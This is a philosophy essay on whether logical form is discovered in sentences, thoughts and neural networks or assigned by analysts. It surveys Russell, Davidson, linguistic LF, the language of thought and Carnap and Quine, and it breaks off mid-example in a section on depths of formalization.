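# Whether logical form is found inside a system or assigned by the analyst

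## Logical form, thoughts and neural networks

Logical form is the structure of a sentence or thought that makes certain inferences involving it valid. "If it rained, the picnic is off" and "if Pat is asleep, Chris is swimming" are about different things, but both have the form "if A then B", so anyone who accepts either sentence and its A must also accept its B. Philosophers disagree about whether this form is a fact about the sentence, or about the mind of whoever thinks it, that logicians discover, or a description that logicians choose because it suits their work. The same disagreement has come up in research on artificial neural networks, where people claim that a trained network computes a logical formula or follows a rule. Unlike with brains, experimenters can record and alter any part of these networks.

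### Valid inference

Assadian's *Formal Logic in Philosophy* defines an argument as valid if its premises cannot be true while its conclusion is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Form* begins with a simple case: "John danced if Mary sang, and Mary sang; so John danced." Someone who reasons this way may be wrong about Mary, but the inference adds no further risk of error. The argument becomes invalid if the second premise and the conclusion are swapped (John danced; so Mary sang), because John may also dance when Mary doesn't sing.

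Neither verdict depends on the fact that the arguments are about dancing. The good argument has the shape "B if A, and A; so B". In standard propositional logic, a conditional is false only when its "if" part is true and its other part is false. Of the four possible combinations of truth and falsity for A and B, only one makes both premises true, and B is true in that one as well. Every argument of this shape is therefore valid, whatever its subject.

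The validity of other arguments depends on structure inside their sentences. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical form* (1996) gives a famous example: all men are mortal; Socrates is a man; therefore, Socrates is mortal. Propositional logic, whose smallest parts are whole sentences, turns this into "P, Q; so R", which is not a valid form. Predicate logic has symbols for properties, individuals and "every", so the premises become ∀x(Fx → Gx), "whatever is F is G", and Fy, "y is F". The conclusion Gy follows. Logicians call this pairing of a sentence or argument with formulas of a logical system "formalization", and the resulting form depends on which system they choose.

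Grammar can be a poor guide to logical form. "Homer talked" and "Nobody talked" both consist of a subject followed by a verb. "Homer talked" implies that someone talked. If "Nobody talked" had the same logical form, it would also imply that someone talked, which is absurd. In the logic that Gottlob Frege published in 1879, "Nobody talked" becomes ¬∃x Talked(x) (there is no x such that x talked), which contains no name corresponding to "Nobody".

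### Sentences, thoughts and physical processes

Sentences, thoughts and neural networks can all be said to have a logical form. Sentences are the obvious candidates, and the evidence about their form is public because we can ask speakers which sentences follow from which others.

Thoughts are mental states with content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* gives the example of a belief that whales are mammals, which is a mental event that carries a representation with that meaning. An English speaker and a Japanese speaker can presumably share the belief even if they have no sentence in common. Whether the representation has parts arranged like those of a sentence is a separate question. The best-known claim that it does is the language of thought hypothesis, which Porot and Mandelbaum (2025), in *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, describe as a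 thesis about the structure of mental representations.

People also attribute logical form to physical processes, such as activity in a brain, voltages in a circuit or numbers changing inside a neural network. If they say that such a process has the form "if A then B", they are claiming that it carries out a computation with that structure. A physical system implements a computation when it carries it out, and the evidence for implementation is causal evidence about which parts of the system affect which others.

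Ordinary words often don't distinguish between the different things that can have logical form. "Inference" can mean the act of drawing a conclusion or the relation between premises and conclusion, which holds even if nobody ever reasons that way. A person may utter a conditional even though no part of the brain process behind it corresponds to "if". So an answer about one bearer of form need not apply to another, and a philosopher can consistently think that logicians assign forms to sentences while brains have computational structure regardless of any logician.

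### The two views in outline

On the discovery view, a thought or sentence has a logical form regardless of any analyst's purposes, so a formula describes that form and can be wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Frege compared natural language to the eye and a good formal language to a microscope that reveals otherwise unobservable structure. People who hold the view disagree about where the structure lies. In *Establishing Logical Forms*, Peregrin and Svoboda (2023), who reject the view, say that philosophers have looked for it in a realm of pure thought, in the concepts in human minds and in the material world itself. The view also allows more than one kind of logical form. Iacona (2016), in *Two Notions of Logical Form*, argues that logic needs one notion and the theory of meaning another, and Sagi (2020), in *Logic in Natural Language*, reads both of his notions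 as descriptive.

On the assignment view, an analyst gives a sentence or thought its logical form, relative to a logical system and a purpose. Peregrin and Svoboda identify the form with the formula and say that forms are "not discovered, but rather posited" in the course of analysis. Sagi holds that reasoners and interpreters assign a form and commit themselves to it, as players commit to rules before a game. The choice of form is still constrained. Peregrin and Svoboda liken the laws of logic to traffic rules, which are partly conventional but far from haphazard.

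The two views differ on how to choose between formalizations of "Some boy sang". The sentence can be formalized as "there is something that is a boy and that sang" or as "for some individual among the boys, that individual sang". These are logically equivalent, so, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, logic provides no reason to prefer either. A defender of the discovery view can still ask which one matches the structure of the sentence, or of the thought behind it, and may look to linguistics or psychology for an answer, while a defender of the assignment view will ask what the formalization is for.

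### The matching-pairs formula

A task from the study of animal and infant minds raises the same difficulty in a form that one can test on a machine. In the task, which the psychologist David Premack introduced in 1983, the subject is given two pairs of objects, say two shapes and two faces, and judges whether the relation within one pair (same or different) also holds within the other. The correct answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025), humans and chimpanzees succeed, though chimpanzees and two-year-old children need the help of explicit symbols, while pigeons and other primates have not shown success.

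Suppose each object comes in only two kinds, so that four yes/no inputs describe the scene: *a* and *b* record whether each shape is a diamond, *c* and *d* whether each face is smiling. The symbol ↔ ("if and only if") makes a statement that is true when its two sides have the same truth value. Then a↔b is true when the shapes match, c↔d is true when the faces match, and the whole task is the formula

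(a↔b)↔(c↔d).

Geiger and colleagues draw it as a circuit of three identical gates, two that each compare a pair and one that compares their results.

The letters can be regrouped as (a↔c)↔(b↔d) without changing any of the answers. This formula compares the first shape with the first face. Comparing a diamond with a smile is odd, but a system that receives only ones and zeros can make the comparison without difficulty.

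| a, b, c, d | a↔b | c↔d | (a↔b)↔(c↔d) | a↔c | b↔d | (a↔c)↔(b↔d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes, yes, yes, yes | true | true | true | true | true | true |
| yes, yes, no, no | true | true | true | false | false | true |
| yes, no, yes, no | false | false | true | true | true | true |
| yes, yes, yes, no | true | false | false | true | false | false |
| yes, no, no, no | false | true | false | false | true | false |

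The remaining eleven rows agree too, and a short proof covers every possible grouping. When all four inputs are "yes", each ↔ compares true with true, so the formula is true. Flipping one input changes the value of the innermost ↔ that contains it, which changes the value of the ↔ around that one, and so on up to the top, so a single flip always reverses the answer. Any row of the table can be reached from the all-yes row by flipping inputs one at a time. The formula is therefore true exactly when the number of "no" inputs is even, wherever the brackets are placed. With four inputs, that is the same as an even number of "yes" inputs.

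If left-right order is ignored, there are fifteen ways to bracket four letters with ↔, three that pair them off and twelve nested ones such as ((a↔b)↔c)↔d. All fifteen have the same truth table. A procedure that forms no pairs and only checks whether the number of "yes" inputs is even also produces that table. An observer could therefore try all sixteen possible inputs without learning which formula, if any, the system follows. The formulas do differ in the columns for their subformulas. On "yes, no, yes, no", for example, one formula has two false intermediate values and another has two true ones.

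Once there are three or more possible items, the answer can depend on how the items are paired. *Same* is then a relation between items, as in *Relational reasoning and generalization using non-symbolic neural networks* (2020), which describes such tasks with a predicate that returns true if its two inputs are identical in some respect and false otherwise. For the items A, B, A, C, pairing neighbours gives "different" (A, B) and "different" (A, C), so the answer is "yes". Pairing the first with the third and the second with the fourth gives "same" (A, A) and "different" (B, C), so the answer is "no".

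| Items shown | 1 with 2, 3 with 4 | 1 with 3, 2 with 4 | 1 with 4, 2 with 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, A, C | yes | no | yes |
| A, B, C, A | yes | yes | no |
| A, A, B, C | no | yes | yes |

Any two of these rows distinguish the three pairings. The twelve nested groupings are ruled out because they would have to compare an item with a verdict. Behaviour can therefore exclude some candidates once the inputs are rich enough, but it cannot exclude every alternative. For example, a system could check whether the first pair matches. If it does, the system would report whether the second pair matches, and if it doesn't, the system would report whether the second pair fails to match. Its answers would always agree with the first column, as would those of a large enough memorised list.

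### Neural networks

The obvious next step is to look inside the system, which can be done thoroughly with a neural network. A network is a chain of calculations on lists of numbers, carried out by units arranged in layers. The first layer holds the input, which for the matching-pairs formula could be four ones and zeros. Each unit in the next layer multiplies every number in the layer below by a weight, adds up the products and applies a simple function to the sum, commonly one that keeps a positive number and replaces a negative one with zero. A unit with weights 1 and −1 on *a* and *b*, and 0 on the rest, gives 1 for "yes, no" and 0 for everything else. A second unit with the weights reversed gives 1 for "no, yes". Geiger and colleagues build a small network for the entire formula by hand from units like these.

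The number a unit produces is its activation. The activations of a layer with a hundred units form a vector, a list of a hundred numbers, which we can picture as a point in a space with a hundred dimensions. Each layer turns one such vector into another until the last layer gives the answer. Large language models work on the same principles. They take pieces of text as input and have billions of weights.

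A network usually gets its weights from training, not from someone choosing them by hand. Training starts from random weights, runs the network on an example, measures the error in its output and works backwards through the layers to find how a small change in each weight would affect that error. It then adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error and goes on to the next example. Nobody writes a rule into the network. Trained networks also tend to have overlapping encodings, in which many units share a piece of information and each unit has a share in several, rather than a separate unit for each idea. Geiger and colleagues count this among the main lessons of neural-network research in the 1980s. "The first pair matches" may correspond to a weighted sum of a whole layer's activations, that is, to a direction in the space of those activations.

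Researchers can read a network's activations or change them. Reading them means recording a layer's vector on many inputs and looking for a pattern that distinguishes, for example, matching first pairs from mismatched ones. Finding such a pattern shows that the information is present, but the network may not use it.

In an intervention, the researcher changes an internal state and observes the effects downstream. A common version, the interchange intervention (also known as activation patching), replaces part of the network's state on one input with the corresponding part from another input. For example, a researcher could run the network on "yes, no, yes, no", for which the right answer is "yes", and replace some units' activations with those from "yes, yes, yes, yes". If those units encode whether *a* matches *b*, and the rest of the network uses them as (a↔b)↔(c↔d) requires, the answer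 should switch to "no". If they encode whether *a* matches *c*, the answer should stay "yes", because *a* matches *c* on both inputs. The two hypotheses therefore predict different results, although no test of behaviour on yes/no inputs could separate them.

### Predictions about untested cases

It matters which formula is the right one to ascribe, because claiming that a system follows a rule lets us predict what it will do in untested cases. Suppose a system has only ever been given two items, A and B, and gets all sixteen arrangements right. A list of the sixteen answers is a complete record, but it gives no reason to expect any particular answer when a third item appears. Two people who have seen this same behaviour and ascribe different rules to the system can disagree about how it will answer A, B, A, C. Someone who thinks it compares neighbours expects "yes", while someone who thinks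 it compares first with third and second with fourth expects "no".

Geiger and colleagues give the example of a child who passes the test on shapes and faces and can also tell an up arrow from a down arrow. If she has learned the general rule, she should manage shapes and arrows without further teaching. If she fails, they would conclude that the original test didn't measure the competence it was meant to, and that whatever in her head registered "same" did so only within a limited domain. The prediction also depends on how the system carries out the rule, since a new item has to reach the same comparison step as the old ones. They see little hope of this happening if the structure an analyst ascribes to the system doesn't match how it works, however well that structure fits the answers already recorded.

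## Arguments that logical form is there to be discovered

Speakers can draw inferences from sentences they have never heard before. Someone who hears "The plumber mended the trombone reluctantly" for the first time can tell that, if it is true, the plumber mended the trombone. Defenders of the discovery view think that speakers can do this because the sentences, or the thoughts behind them, had a structure before any logician wrote it down. Some argue from the inferences themselves, others from grammar, and others from facts about which thoughts a mind can have.

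### Inferences that follow a pattern

The argument from explanation runs as follows.

1. Speakers accept an unlimited number of inferences of the same pattern, many of them in words that they have never met in combination.
2. They can't have learned these inferences one by one, so something that the sentences have in common must explain why they accept them all.
3. A shared structure explains this better than anything else does.

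So the sentences have that structure, and a formula that captures it is a description. The argument depends on how much the structure explains and on whether a simpler account would explain as much. Bertrand Russell's analysis of "the" and Donald Davidson's analysis of adverbs are the standard test cases.

"The present king of France is bald" looks like "Louis XIV was bald", with a phrase that picks someone out and a predicate that describes him. But France has no king, and the sentence still means something. In 1905 Russell proposed that its form is

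∃x(King(x) ∧ ∀y(King(y) → y = x) ∧ Bald(x)),

or "someone is king of France, nobody else is, and he is bald". No part of the formula stands for a king, so its meaning doesn't depend on there being one.

The analysis also solves a puzzle about "The king of France is bald or the king of France is not bald", which seems to be a truth of logic but also seems to imply that France has a king. Kirk Ludwig's handbook chapter *Logical Form* explains that Russell's formula has two places for "not". The sentence is a logical truth if "not" governs the whole formula, but then it doesn't imply that there is a king. If "not" governs only "bald", the sentence does imply that there is a king but is no longer a logical truth. The position of "not" makes no difference in "Louis XIV is not bald".

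Peter Strawson objected to Russell in 1950 that if France has no king, someone who calls the king bald has said nothing true or false. On his view the sentence presupposes that there is a king rather than asserting it, which is why people respond with "There is no king of France" and not with a denial. Defenders of Russell answer that "My father is the present king of France" strikes people as plainly false, even though the description in it fits nobody either. They can also explain the usual response. Someone who simply denied that the king is bald would seem to think he has hair, so a helpful speaker says that there is no king.

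This reply supports Russell's account of when the sentence is true, but leaves open whether the sentence has the structure of his formula. Ludwig thinks it doesn't, because of the word "most". "Most philosophers are rich" can't mean "most things are such that, if they are philosophers, they are rich". That would be true even if every philosopher were poor, because most things aren't philosophers. It also can't mean "most things are rich philosophers". The sentence needs a quantifier that ranges only over philosophers, and since "all", "some" and "the" occupy the same grammatical position as "most", Ludwig treats them the same way. "The king of France is bald" becomes [The x: King(x)] Bald(x), without the "and" and "if" in Russell's version.

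"Most" therefore provides a reason to prefer one formalization of "Some boy sang" to another, even when the two are logically equivalent. But treating words like "some" and "most" uniformly is also convenient for the theorist. It is evidence about the sentences only if speakers treat these words uniformly too.

The choice of notation also affects what counts as structure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers the inference "The boy sang, so some boy sang". If the premise has the form "some boy sang, and there is exactly one boy", the inference just drops half of a conjunction. If the premise has the form [The x: Boy(x)] Sang(x), it differs from the conclusion only in having "the" instead of "some", and the inference depends on what those two words mean. Speakers find the inference equally obvious whichever formula is right.

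An obvious entailment is weak evidence of structure. The inference from "This is red" to "This is not yellow" seems as secure as a formally valid one, but nobody has found a plausible analysis on which its form accounts for that. *Logical Form and the Vernacular* (Elugardo and Stainton 2001) gives the example of "Shenae knows that fish swim", which entails that she believes it, though not because of the sentence's structure.

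### Davidson on adverbs

Davidson's case is stronger because the pattern yields so many inferences. Removing one or more of the four modifiers from "Brutus stabbed Caesar violently with a knife in Rome in March" gives fifteen shorter sentences, all entailed by the original. If a logician treats "stabbed violently" as a single unanalysed predicate, the inference from "Brutus stabbed Caesar violently" to "Brutus stabbed Caesar" has the same form as the invalid inference from "Juliet kicked Romeo" to "Juliet kissed Romeo".

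In 1967 Davidson proposed that sentences about actions contain a hidden quantifier over events. "Brutus stabbed Caesar violently" becomes

∃e(Stabbing(e, Brutus, Caesar) ∧ Violent(e)),

or "there was an event that was a stabbing of Caesar by Brutus and that was violent". If some event was both a stabbing of Caesar by Brutus and violent, then some event was a stabbing of Caesar by Brutus, which is what "Brutus stabbed Caesar" means on this analysis. Each further modifier adds another conjunct about the same event, and a speaker who drops a modifier drops a conjunct.

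The formula also gives the right result where an inference fails. "Brutus stabbed Caesar violently" and "Brutus stabbed Caesar with a knife" don't together imply that Brutus stabbed Caesar violently with a knife, because there may have been two stabbings. The two quantifiers in the formulas may likewise pick out different events. If we add the premise that Brutus stabbed Caesar only once, the conclusion follows. Ludwig uses the same premise to derive "Brutus's stabbing of Caesar was violent". Since "violent" openly describes an event in that sentence, it would be odd if it had an unrelated function in "violently".

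A sceptic can attribute all this to word meaning. Perhaps it is part of the meaning of "violently", "with a knife" and similar expressions that whatever someone does violently or with a knife, they do. This one rule would cover unlimited cases without any hidden quantifier. The sceptic can add that some adverbs can't be dropped. "Brutus almost stabbed Caesar" doesn't imply that Brutus stabbed him, although it looks just like "Brutus violently stabbed Caesar", so the inference depends on the particular adverb and not only on the arrangement of the words.

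A defender of events can answer the objection about "almost". We can say that the stabbing was violent, but not that it was "almost", which gives us a reason to put the two words in different classes before we look at which inferences are valid. The sceptic would also have to add to the rule to get the inferences that use "only once", which the event formula already covers.

Other adverbs fit the event analysis less well. Ludwig's *Adverbs of Action and Logical Form* lists adverbs of frequency, such as "often", alongside those of manner, place and time. If Brutus often stabbed Caesar, then he stabbed him, but no single stabbing was frequent, so this inference needs a different explanation. For the modifiers it covers, the event analysis is on balance better than a bare list of word meanings because it connects several kinds of inference. The fact that "violently" can be dropped would not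 be enough by itself to show this.

A more general objection is that someone has to paraphrase a sentence before logic applies to it. *Brutus stabbed Caesar*, for example, contains no word for "there is an event". *The inconspicuous role of paraphrase* (1991) uses Davidson's adverbs to argue that, because of this need for paraphrase, the claim that arguments are valid in virtue of their form needs severe qualification. *Logical Particularism* (2018) goes further and denies that validity is a property of logical forms at all. A defender of the discovery view can reply that a paraphrase is a hypothesis, which we can test by its further consequences, as with "only once". W. V. O. Quine, by contrast, regarded such formulas as proposals for how to talk when doing science. If paraphrases are hypotheses, they must be about something, and one candidate is the grammar in speakers' heads.

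### The linguists' LF

The argument from grammar begins with the fact that the order of the words in a sentence underdetermines its structure.

1. To explain what speakers can and can't mean by their sentences, linguists posit syntactic structure that nobody hears.
2. One level of this structure, LF, settles the scope of quantifiers, and many inferences depend on scope.
3. If the theory is correct, speakers really do represent sentences at this level.

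So sentences have a logically important structure that linguists discover by ordinary empirical work.

"Some boy likes every doctor" can mean that one particular boy likes all the doctors, or that each doctor has some boy who likes him, perhaps a different boy for each. According to the theory, speakers have a second representation of the sentence, in addition to the one that determines pronunciation. In that representation the quantifier phrases have moved to the front and left numbered gaps behind, an operation that linguists call Quantifier Raising. The two readings are then

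[some boy]₁ [every doctor]₂ (__₁ likes __₂)

[every doctor]₂ [some boy]₁ (__₁ likes __₂),

and it is trivial to turn either into a formula of predicate logic.

Audible movement is some evidence that silent movement is not just a convenient invention. In "Mary wondered who John saw", "who" is the object of "saw" but comes before "John". The Chinese question word stays in its original position, and a sentence that reads word for word "Zhangsan know Lisi bought what" is ambiguous. It can state that Zhangsan knows what Lisi bought, or it can ask which thing Zhangsan knows that Lisi bought. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that linguists explain the ambiguity by supposing that the Chinese question word moves silently, as English question words move audibly.

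Missing readings are even better evidence. "Was the boy who lost kept crying?" can't be a question about whether the boy who was lost kept crying, because English doesn't allow "was" to move out of the clause that begins with "who". Similarly, "No patient who saw every doctor is healthy" can't mean that, for every doctor, no patient who saw that doctor is healthy. A logician can easily write a formula for that reading, but speakers don't interpret the sentence that way. A similar ban on moving "every doctor" out of its clause would explain why. If logical structure were only what an analyst chose to impose, we would have no reason to expect this reading to be missing.

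Some linguists reject Quantifier Raising. Richard Montague had already shown in 1970 that an algorithm can pair sentences containing quantifiers with logical formulas, and one can accept his algorithm without thinking that its steps correspond to anything in a speaker's head. But something must account for the missing readings, so the dispute is over which grammatical structure does.

Even if LF exists, it need not be the logician's form, despite the name. Ludwig points out that linguists might abandon LF for empirical reasons, but sentences would still have logical forms. "Nobody talked" would still not imply that somebody did. An LF is also another arrangement of symbols, so we still need an account of how its parts help determine whether the sentence is true or false.

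The philosopher Stephen Stich argued in 1975 that linguists and logicians have different projects, and that a linguist studying natural language empirically has no legitimate use for the notion of logical form. That seems too strong if scope is part of grammar, since scope affects which inferences are valid. But Robert May, who wrote a book on LF, also has trouble with the word "logical". In *Comments on Lepore and Ludwig "Conceptions of Logical Form"*, he says he doesn't know what distinguishes logical form from other kinds of form, and that without a contrast the term becomes trivial.

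### Lepore and Ludwig on sameness of form

Ernest Lepore and Kirk Ludwig ask when two sentences have the same logical form, rather than identifying logical form with LF or with a formula. They begin by noting that Russell's analysis of "The king of France is bald" can be written with "and" between the expressions it joins, or in Polish notation, which puts every operator in front. The two patterns of symbols differ and the choice between them is arbitrary, so neither can be *the* form of the sentence.

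Their solution builds on Davidson's idea that a theory of meaning should derive the conditions under which each sentence is true from a finite set of axioms about words and constructions. For a tiny language, and leaving out the machinery for quantifiers, the axioms might be these:

- "Ned" refers to Ned, and "Sally" refers to Sally.
- A name, then "loves", then another name is true if and only if what the first name refers to loves what the second refers to.
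- "~" followed by a sentence is true if and only if that sentence is not true.

To find out when "~(Ned loves Sally)" is true, we first apply the axiom for "~" and learn that "Ned loves Sally" must not be true. By the axiom for "loves", this means that what "Ned" refers to must not love what "Sally" refers to. We then apply the axioms for the names and conclude that the sentence is true if and only if Ned does not love Sally. The order of the steps and the kind of axiom used at each step show what every part of the sentence contributes.

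On Lepore and Ludwig's definition, two sentences have the same logical form if and only if there are theories of this kind for their languages, with the same logic, in which the two sentences' derivations match. The derivations must be the same length and use the same rule at each stage. Names must correspond to names, and predicates to predicates with the same number of places, while words such as "not" and "every" must have the same interpretation in both. The theories must also be interpretive, meaning that their axioms translate the words they are about.

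On Ludwig's account, "~(Sally loves Ned)" has the same form as "~(Ned loves Sally)" and as its own translation into a language that puts the verb first. "~(Ned is honest)" has a different form because its predicate has one place. Ludwig also counts "Brutus is an honorable man" and "Brutus is honorable and Brutus is a man" as having the same form, although only the second contains a logical word. He thinks it matters little to a theory of meaning whether a language creates an inference pattern with a special word or with an arrangement of words.

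The definition makes sameness of form independent of any chosen notation, but it still leaves some choices open. Ludwig allows that one could classify the axioms in various ways, and a coarser classification would make more sentences alike in form. He also thinks that how we divide words into logical and non-logical depends on our purposes, which is close to the assignment view. He answers that we learn nothing more about the language from this choice, because the theory has already described what every expression does.

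Much then depends on what "interpretive" means. Ludwig ties meaning to rules that speakers have mastered, so the theory has to fit their competence. But speakers' judgments may fit several sets of axioms, and determining which set describes their competence requires a further argument, of the sort that Gareth Evans and Martin Davies developed.

### Thoughts without sentences

Logical form may belong primarily to thoughts. Elugardo and Stainton argue against "vernacularism", the view that natural-language expressions have logical form fundamentally and everything else has it only derivatively. They define a thing's logical form as whatever about it enables people to recognise what it structurally entails. A thing has its form derivatively if people can recognise those entailments only through something else that has a form. In an example they borrow from Frege, someone who takes a painting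 to express a thought must first come up with a sentence.

Their example is an argument between Alice and Bruce, who has claimed that no objects are coloured. A day or so later, Alice holds up a red pen and says "Red", and Bruce agrees. He also agrees that red things are coloured, and she concludes that there is at least one coloured thing.

1. What Alice conveyed with "Red" served as a premise, and Bruce recognised what followed from it, so it had a logical form.
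2. She uttered a single word, which has no form of the kind that a premise needs.
3. Bruce understood her by applying the word to the pen, without first finding a sentence.

So what she conveyed, a proposition, has its logical form non-derivatively.

The obvious objection to the third premise is that Bruce silently filled in "This is red". Elugardo and Stainton ask why he would have used that sentence rather than "This thing is red" or "The pen in my hand is red". If he had used one of them, he should be able to say which, and he can't. They also deny that "Red" is a shortened sentence, because real ellipsis rarely works at the start of a conversation. Walking into a room and beginning with "Alex does too" would be awkward, but beginning with "Red" is fine.

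Bruce might have recovered a sentence unconsciously, in which case his inability to name it proves little. Elugardo and Stainton reply that vernacularists can't say this, because vernacularists explain thought through public language and don't allow hidden mental states. This reply may work against a strict vernacularist, but a psychologist who allows hidden states can still suppose that Bruce recovered a sentence unconsciously. Elugardo and Stainton suggest that reaction times or brain imaging might provide evidence.

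They argue only that some thoughts have logical form fundamentally, and they allow that sentences may too. This is more modest than the claim that thoughts have form fundamentally and sentences only derivatively. More importantly for the discovery view, they assume that propositions and mental representations have parts. Someone who believes that analysts assign those parts could accept the whole story about Alice and Bruce.

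### The language of thought

In *The Language of Thought* (1975), Jerry Fodor argued that thinking is computation over inner symbols that combine like words in a sentence, and that the mind operates on these symbols according to their structure. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn gave what became the best-known argument for such symbols, the argument from systematicity.

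1. Whoever can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. In general, whoever can think aRb can think bRa.
2. If the first thought consists of symbols for John, Mary and loving in a certain arrangement, a thinker who has it already has everything that the second requires.
3. Accounts without such parts have to add the connection as an extra assumption.

So thoughts have parts that recur in different arrangements. Fodor and Pylyshyn made a similar point about inference. We don't find people who can infer P from "P and Q and R" but not from "P and Q". If both thoughts contain a symbol for "and", a single operation on that symbol explains both inferences. This supports logical form more directly than recurring parts do, since a structure could have recurring parts without any logic in it.

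The main reply is that a mind can be systematic without containing anything like a sentence. In *Tensor Product Variable Binding* (1990), Paul Smolensky showed how a neural network could represent "John loves Mary" as

**john** ⊗ **lover** + **mary** ⊗ **loved**,

where each bold word is a list of numbers and ⊗ multiplies every number in one list by every number in the other. With lists of ten numbers, each product is a grid of a hundred, and the network stores only the sum of the two grids. Exchanging **john** and **mary** gives the representation of "Mary loves John". Every unit may hold a mixture of contributions from both people, and no unit or group of units need stand for John alone.

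Fodor and Brian McLaughlin (1990), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity*, answered that the parts of an ordinary symbol are present whenever the symbol is, and so can cause things. Because the two products are not present separately in the sum, Fodor and McLaughlin held that the products can't cause anything. They added that nothing about such networks guarantees that a network with one of the two representations has the other.

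Neither point is decisive. If the lists for the roles don't interfere with each other, a later layer can multiply the grid by **lover** and recover **john**, so information about who loves whom can affect what happens next. Whether that is enough for **john** to be a part of the representation depends on what it takes to implement a structure. Kenneth Aizawa pointed out in *The Systematicity Arguments* (2003) that symbols don't provide a guarantee either. A programmer could write a symbolic system that accepts "John loves Mary" and rejects "Mary loves John". Both sides need an extra assumption about which combinations the system allows, which is a serious problem for the third premise.

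Maps support the same reply without any mathematics. A map that can show the church north of the inn can also show the inn north of the church, though it has no symbol for "north of". Elisabeth Camp (2007) argues in *Thinking with Maps* that thought could be systematic in this way. But an ordinary map has no good way to show that the inn is closed if the bridge is out, or that the church is in one of two villages. A thinker who reasons with conditionals and alternatives needs more than a map, though perhaps less than a full inner language.

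Recent defenders of the language of thought rely less on systematicity alone. In *The Best Game in Town*, Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum (2023) describe the language of thought as a set of properties that tend to occur together, including separate constituents, predicates with arguments, logical operators, and roles that stay the same when different things fill them. The evidence they review ranges from adult vision to reasoning in infants and animals. They don't claim that all thought has this format, so their view allows that a mind might also use maps.

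The four-cup task is one of the tests for logical operators. An experimenter hides one reward in each of two pairs of cups, then shows that one cup is empty. The other cup in that pair must contain a reward, while each cup in the second pair has only an even chance of containing one. *The Emergence of Reasoning by the Disjunctive Syllogism in Early Childhood* (Mody and Carey, 2016) found that children from about the age of three tend to choose the certain cup. *Reasoning Through the Disjunctive Syllogism in Monkeys* (Ferrigno, Huang and Cantlon, 2021) reported success in baboons. These subjects appear to reason "A or B; not A; so B".

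Subjects might instead keep track of how likely each location is. When the first cup is found empty, the probability for its partner goes from a half to one, and the subject picks the location with the highest probability. Michael Rescorla had proposed this kind of explanation in *Chrysippus' Dog as a Case Study in Non-Linguistic Cognition* (2009), about the ancient story of a dog that sniffs two of three roads, finds no scent and runs down the third without sniffing. Probabilities attached to places on a map would explain the dog's choice without a symbol for "or".

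Success with the cups fits both accounts, but they make different predictions about problems where the alternatives are not places, such as whether a noise means food or danger. A general operation for "or" should also work on those problems, while a map of likely hiding places would not help.

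## Arguments that logical form is assigned for a purpose

A logician who writes p ∨ q for a sentence with "or" in it wants to know whether an argument is valid, and another formula might have served just as well. The logician usually has no theory about what goes on in a child's head when she sees that a cup is empty. Defenders of the assignment view start from this practice. They argue that logicians have good reasons for choosing their languages and formulas, but that matching a form the sentence already had is not one of them.

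### Carnap on choosing a language

In *The Logical Syntax of Language* (1934), the philosopher Rudolf Carnap held that people may build whatever logic they like, as long as they state its rules clearly. Ludwig Wittgenstein had written that we can recognise a truth of logic from its symbols alone. As Sagi recounts, Carnap replied that we can do this only once we have the rules of the language. For example, the string "p or not p" is a law of classical logic but not of intuitionistic logic, where one may assert an "or" statement only if one has a way to establish one of its sides.

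In "Empiricism, Semantics, and Ontology" (1950), Carnap distinguished internal from external questions. An internal question is asked within a language whose rules determine how to settle it. For example, someone who has adopted the language of arithmetic can calculate whether there is a prime number greater than a hundred. A philosopher who asks whether there are really any numbers, and won't accept that calculation as an answer, is asking an external question. Carnap thought that such a question has no true or false answer, and that we can only decide whether the language of numbers is useful enough to adopt.

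Peregrin and Svoboda apply Carnap's terms "internal" and "external" to questions about formalization. Once we have chosen predicate logic, whether "Some boy sang" should become ∃x(Boy(x) ∧ Sang(x)) or ∀x(Boy(x) → Sang(x)) is an internal question, and the second formula is simply wrong. Whether to use predicate logic at all is an external question, and the answer may depend on what we want to do. If Carnap is right about external questions, we must choose a language before we can say what a sentence's logical form is, and no fact makes that choice correct.

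The last step is the contentious one. A biologist can describe an animal by its organs or by its cells, and the animal has both. The choice of vocabulary is practical, but the description may still capture something that was already there. Carnap's distinction supports the assignment view only if no logical language fits the structure of speech or thought better than the others do, and defenders of a language of thought deny that condition.

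### Quine on regimentation

Quine doubted that we can separate choosing a language from accepting a theory as neatly as Carnap supposed, but he agreed that we introduce logical notation for a purpose. In *Word and Object* (1960), he described regimentation, in which we rewrite sentences in a narrow notation, made up mainly of predicates, variables, quantifiers and words like "not" and "and", to simplify our theories and make their inferences easier to check. The new sentence need not mean the same as the old one. It only has to serve the speaker's purpose in using the old one, and the speaker judges whether it does.

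If we only want to know whether she took the pills, we can formalize "She took the pills and fell ill" as p ∧ q. But the order of the halves makes no difference in p ∧ q, while "She fell ill and took the pills" suggests a different course of events. If we want to know whether the pills made her ill, we need a formula with variables for times.

Quine concluded that logicians should expose "no more logical structure than seems useful" for the inquiry at hand. He cited the psychiatrist Adolf Meyer's advice not to scratch where it doesn't itch. This maxim of shallow analysis fits well with the view that logical form is assigned, but it is also compatible with the view that form is discovered, since someone who finds a structure may report only the part that matters.

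Stich (1975), in *Logical Form and Natural Language*, takes Quine's ideas further. He holds that a law of logic is a generalization about truth, such as that every sentence of the form "p or it is not the case that p" is true, and that we test a system of such laws together with the rest of science, much as physicists test a geometry. Logicians may invent notation, just as physicists replaced "warm" and "cold" with talk of temperature. Stich concludes that ordinary English contains hardly any logical truths, because words like "if" and "any" are too ambiguous. He admits that this clashes with Quine's remark that we learn logic in learning language.

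Stich also has a good argument that being able to translate English into predicate logic easily does not show that the English already had the structure of the formulas. Students soon learn to do this, but a trained physicist can put everyday remarks into technical terms just as easily, and nobody thinks that those terms were hidden in the remarks. So easy paraphrase is much weaker evidence of hidden structure than the missing reading of "No patient who saw every doctor is healthy".

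### One argument at three depths

The premises "If Ann sang loudly, Bob woke" and "Ann sang loudly" entail several conclusions, and how many of them a formalization captures depends on its depth. The shallowest one uses a letter for each whole sentence:

p → q, p.

The next uses names and predicates, with L(x) for "x sang loudly" and W(x) for "x woke":

L(a) → W(b), L(a).

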